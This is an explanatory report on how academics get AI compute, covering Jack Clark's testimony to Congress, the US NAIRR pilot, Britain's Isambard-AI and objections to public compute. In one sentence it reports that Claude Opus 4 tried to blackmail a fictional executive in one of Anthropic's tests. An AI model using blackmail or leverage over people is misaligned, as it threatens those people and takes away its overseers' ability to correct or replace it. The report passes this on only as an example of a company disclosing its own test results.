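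The models scientists use are usually small. In 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models they adopted had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of the models that developers built had more. Papers that used larger models tended to get more citations, although this link has the same confounding problem as the one Hao and colleagues found. A small model may be the right tool for counting cells in a microscope image, so not every scientist who uses one is short of compute.

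Building on other people's models saves academics a lot of money but leaves them dependent on whoever releases the models. A company that publishes one model's parameters can withhold the next one's. Researchers can query a closed model through the company's interface but can't inspect it, and they may not be able to repeat an experiment once the company changes or withdraws the model. Between 2020 and 2023, use of closed models without modification grew more than fivefold a year, from a small base, compared with 24% a year for open ones.

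The way researchers get compute may affect whether they use open or closed models. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) analysed the funding behind 104,226 papers. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, while those with donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to use open models and build on them. Credits might steer researchers towards closed models, but people who already want a company's model are also the most likely to apply for its credits. In the Global South, the share of papers using foundation models only through a company's interface rose from 0.4% to 10%, the highest of any group of countries.

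## Should governments buy compute for universities, and has it worked?

Companies that give researchers cloud credits or access to their models also choose who gets them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has told Congress that such access is not enough and that the government should build large-scale computing for researchers. The United States has since tried a small version of this idea, the NAIRR pilot, which has helped hundreds of research teams but operates at a far smaller scale than companies do.

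### Jack Clark's case

*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2024), prepared for the House Science Committee, estimates that a large AI system cost $10,000 to $100,000 to develop before 2020, which a university could raise through ordinary grants. It puts the cost of training a frontier system at $1–5 million in 2020, $10–20 million in 2021 and 2022, and $50–100 million in 2022 and 2023. Clark drew these figures from Anthropic's own work and from published papers, and he thought $1 billion training runs were possible from late 2025. Costs did not rise that fast for every model, but even Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, far more than a university grant.

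A cheaper remedy would be for companies to let academics use their finished models. Anthropic already did so, free or at a discount, mostly for people working on safety. Clark called this necessary but not sufficient, for three reasons:

- **Money:** Anthropic pays for every query a researcher makes, and other companies may not want to.
- **Training:** Anthropic's staff have to teach outside researchers to use the models well and help them when something breaks.
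- **Selection:** Anthropic favours safety research because it knows the subject, and has no easy way to tell whether other projects would be a better use of its models.

A company that picks its outside researchers also has a conflict of interest, which Clark did not raise, because those researchers might find its faults.

Clark hoped NAIRR would help academics study industry's models, build public computing capacity and train scientists who would otherwise have to join a company to learn how to build very large systems. His ambitions for capacity seem to have grown. In *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2022), his testimony to a Senate committee, he expected industry to keep defining the frontier and wanted academics to work "sufficiently close to it" to help check the safety of the newest systems. In his 2024 testimony, he wanted NAIRR to help them "work at the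 same scale as industry", although elsewhere in it he allowed for a scale only close to industry's.

These goals have very different costs. A lab can test an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier with a modest number of GPUs, but working at industry's scale requires buying as much hardware as the large companies do. Clark's example was Meta's plan to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which he valued at about $10.5 billion. The entire 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that runs NAIRR, was $8.75 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026).

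At the 2024 hearing, the committee's chair asked how NAIRR could keep up with rising costs. Clark suggested reserving part of it for "a small number of big-ticket projects each year", the American Institute of Physics reported.

Clark was speaking for Anthropic, which supported the pilot as one of its 25 non-governmental partners. The company benefits if the public pays to train researchers on its models, and if more people learn to build large models. But a company that only wanted to keep academics dependent on it would be unlikely to ask the government to give them industry-scale computing.

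In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), given to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Clark asked for controls on chip exports, federal testing of AI models, faster adoption of AI by government and more electricity generation. He did not mention NAIRR or academic compute. The hearing was about competition with China, so the omission is weak evidence that his priorities had changed. Still, in 2022 he had presented NAIRR partly as a way for the United States to stay ahead, an argument that would also have suited the 2025 hearing.

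### Does outside scrutiny need more compute?

Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute mainly so that academics can check the models companies build. Companies have commercial reasons to test their own products, but these may be too weak because customers and regulators understand the risks poorly, some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and releasing a model before competitors do can be more profitable than testing it for longer. A tenured professor can also publish an embarrassing result more safely than an employee can. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of a Google employee who was reportedly dismissed after co-writing a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models.

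One study compared how open companies and academics are, using a sample of 565 NeurIPS papers. Of these, 94 presented new models, and 69 of the 94 came with code. A logistic regression then related code release to the share of authors from industry, controlling for the year and the number of authors. All-academic teams released code for 81.4% of their papers, or odds of about 4.4 to 1. The regression multiplies those odds by 0.219 for an all-industry team, which gives a predicted release rate of about 49%, about 32 percentage points lower.

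The sample is too small to estimate this gap precisely. The coefficient is −1.52 with a standard error of 0.72, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 percentage points to more than 60. Releasing code also differs from reporting flaws. Companies do sometimes publish unflattering results. For example, Clark told Congress in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional executive in one of Anthropic's own tests. Outsiders can't tell how many such results companies don't publish.

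Much of the best-known outside scrutiny required access to a product but little compute. In 2022 Clark pointed to *Gender Shades*, a study in which outside researchers found harmful biases in commercial facial recognition. The US standards agency, NIST, later made its own facial-recognition tests more detailed. Clark also noted that outside users had found that GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could do simple programming. Neither discovery required training a large model. Compute matters more for finding out why a model has a flaw, which can require training several versions under different conditions.

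This may be why Besiroglu and colleagues ask for more than GPUs. They would direct public compute to work that companies have little reason to fund, such as interpreting large models, making them safer, building models for neglected tropical diseases or less widely spoken languages, and trying unusual ideas that will probably fail. They also want companies to offer structured access, in which outside researchers use a model under controlled conditions without receiving a copy. That protects the company's intellectual property, but someone still has to decide who gets access and how to prevent misuse. They suggest that NAIRR could set common rules, which would ease Clark's selection problem. They also recommend independent audits, because they expect academics to do a smaller share of the checking in future, however much compute governments buy.

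### From a research cloud to NAIRR

In 2020 Stanford HAI led universities in calling for a national research cloud, an idea that Ahmed and Wahed also supported. Through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress set up a task force to plan one. In its final report in January 2023, the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

NSF started the NAIRR pilot a year later with far less money. The fiscal 2026 spending package included $30 million for it, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is about 7% of the yearly average the task force had proposed. The pilot also uses supercomputers that the government already pays for and contributions from companies, so the comparison understates its resources. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026).

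The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF kept it going, and in September awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center runs with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its staff will run a single portal for applications, coordinate the organisations that supply compute, and train and support users, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The centre can't use the money to buy computers or pay for research (Grantexec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). NSF separately announced a $100 million programme in August for state and regional hubs to expand access to AI computing.

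Congress has been slower to give NAIRR a legal basis. In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act (Axios, 2024), but that Congress ended without passing it. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in March 2025, and the committee approved it again, 29 to 0, on 25 June 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed that vote as the latest action.

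The bill would also commit the government to rather little. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would establish NAIRR only if NSF's director judged the pilot a success, and it authorises no specific sum. NSF would have to seek donated resources and offer a free tier, sized according to what Congress appropriates. It could charge for use beyond that tier.

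NAIRR's future budget therefore depends on yearly decisions about funding for NSF, which is under heavy pressure. FABBS reports that for fiscal 2027 the White House requested $4 billion for NSF and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, both well below the previous year's $8.75 billion. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer wrote that the operations centre was still working out how the permanent resource would function.

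### How much compute, and for whom

CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimates that the machines behind the pilot had a combined capacity of 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second. That is roughly the capacity of 5,000 H100s. Meta's planned stock of chips was 70 times as large, though it was for the whole company, not a single cluster.

NAIRR projects could use the machines only part of the time. CSET estimated their total allocation at about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which the machines could complete in ten days at full speed. That total is about 3% of a 10^26 FLOP training run, and no single project could have received all of it because the compute was spread across many separate systems.

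The number of users grew quickly. The pilot's first round, in 2024, supported 35 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). After two and a half years, the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, Bruch reports.

There is less evidence on unmet demand. Slides from the NAIRR Pilot in about spring 2025 list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, so at least 250 requests had not led to an approved project. Some of those may have been pending, ineligible or badly prepared. The figures also leave out anyone who never applied, and they don't show how many of the GPU-hours applicants wanted were granted. According to the same slides, 80% of the partners' contributions were used. If a fifth of the donated resources went unused while requests went unapproved, some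 of the donations may not have been what researchers needed.

A typical project's share was probably small. If NSF had divided CSET's total evenly among 350 projects, each would have received about 9 × 10^21 operations at peak speed. Four H100s could do that much in about five weeks, by CSET's conversion. The real shares varied and partners added resources later, but one published example is similar in size. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and his colleagues received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. If those were GPU-hours, they are equal to running four GPUs for 52 days.

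That is a real help to a researcher with a few gaming GPUs, but it barely narrows the gap with Meta. It is less clear whether it led to better research. NSF says the projects "may have been difficult or impossible to pursue" without the pilot, but a count of projects can't show how many would have gone ahead anyway. Comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out would be a better test.

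The United Kingdom instead bought large machines specifically for AI. In 2023 the government committed £300 million to its AI Research Resource, a figure that Clark cited to Congress as a model. The main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing a GPU from the same generation as the H100. It has slightly more capacity than CSET estimated for all the US pilot's systems combined, and the UK has a fifth of the US population. However, American researchers also have other public supercomputers.

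British funding has been unsteady too. A new government shelved a planned £500 million expansion in August 2024, then promised in January 2025 to increase capacity twentyfold by 2030.

The table shows how long each set of chips would take to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times that amount. The times are based on each chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and all the chips working on one job. Using all the chips for one job is realistic for Isambard-AI but not for the pilot.

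| Owner or programme | H100s or similar chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| University lab | 4 | 200 years |
| NAIRR pilot | about 5,000 | 58 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 53 days |
| Meta's plan for the end of 2024 | 350,000 | 20 hours |

### Objections to public compute

The table shows why critics say that a shared resource spreads compute too thinly to reach the frontier. Britain could train a fairly large model on Isambard-AI, but all other work on the machine would have to stop for nearly two months. Clark's plan to reserve part of NAIRR for a few big projects would ease this trade-off, but each big project would still take compute from hundreds of small ones. For now the small projects probably deserve priority, because the typical academic has about four GPUs and many useful experiments need only slightly more. But a programme that puts small projects first will mostly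 narrow the gap among universities, and its supporters shouldn't promise that it will close the gap with companies.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and the non-profit Data & Society argued in 2021 that NAIRR would probably rent much of its compute from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They said public money would then strengthen the companies whose dominance the programme was meant to reduce.

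The pilot has partly avoided this by relying on public supercomputers and donations. But donating access is also a way for companies to win future customers, and it may steer researchers towards closed models. Government-owned machines reduce dependence on cloud companies, but Isambard-AI still runs on Nvidia's chips.

Universities could also lend one another spare computer time under agreements that spell out what each gets in return, as Klosowski (2026) proposes in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*. This would cost little, but it depends on universities having time to spare, and some academics already wait days for their turn on a cluster.

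Answers to the CSET survey suggest that grants or staff might do more good than GPUs. Grants have become harder to win. NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, according to Allen and Taufer.

At its current size, the pilot takes little money from other research. Its $30 million is about 0.3% of NSF's budget and would pay for 100 grants of $300,000. Sharing spare time on an existing supercomputer also takes little from other researchers, because that time can't be used to pay a student's salary. The operations centre provides some of the help that researchers say they lack, since much of its work is training and support. The objection would be much stronger against the task force's $2.6 billion, especially if NSF's budget falls.

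Wider access to large-scale compute could also help someone build a dangerous system, which is one reason Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute tied to work that reduces risk. In 2022 Clark asked which experiments should be allowed to use a large amount of NAIRR's resources. The House Science Committee's bill would have NSF review the programme's resources for safety and security and exclude organisations that operate in certain foreign countries. The bill doesn't require separate approval for very large training runs.

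The risk of misuse is small for now, because each project gets only four GPUs for a few weeks. Nobody could train a frontier model on that, and stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes so little compute that anyone who wanted to do it wouldn't need NAIRR. The risk would grow if NSF took Clark's advice and gave a few projects a large share of the machines, but NSF could then review each of those projects before it started.
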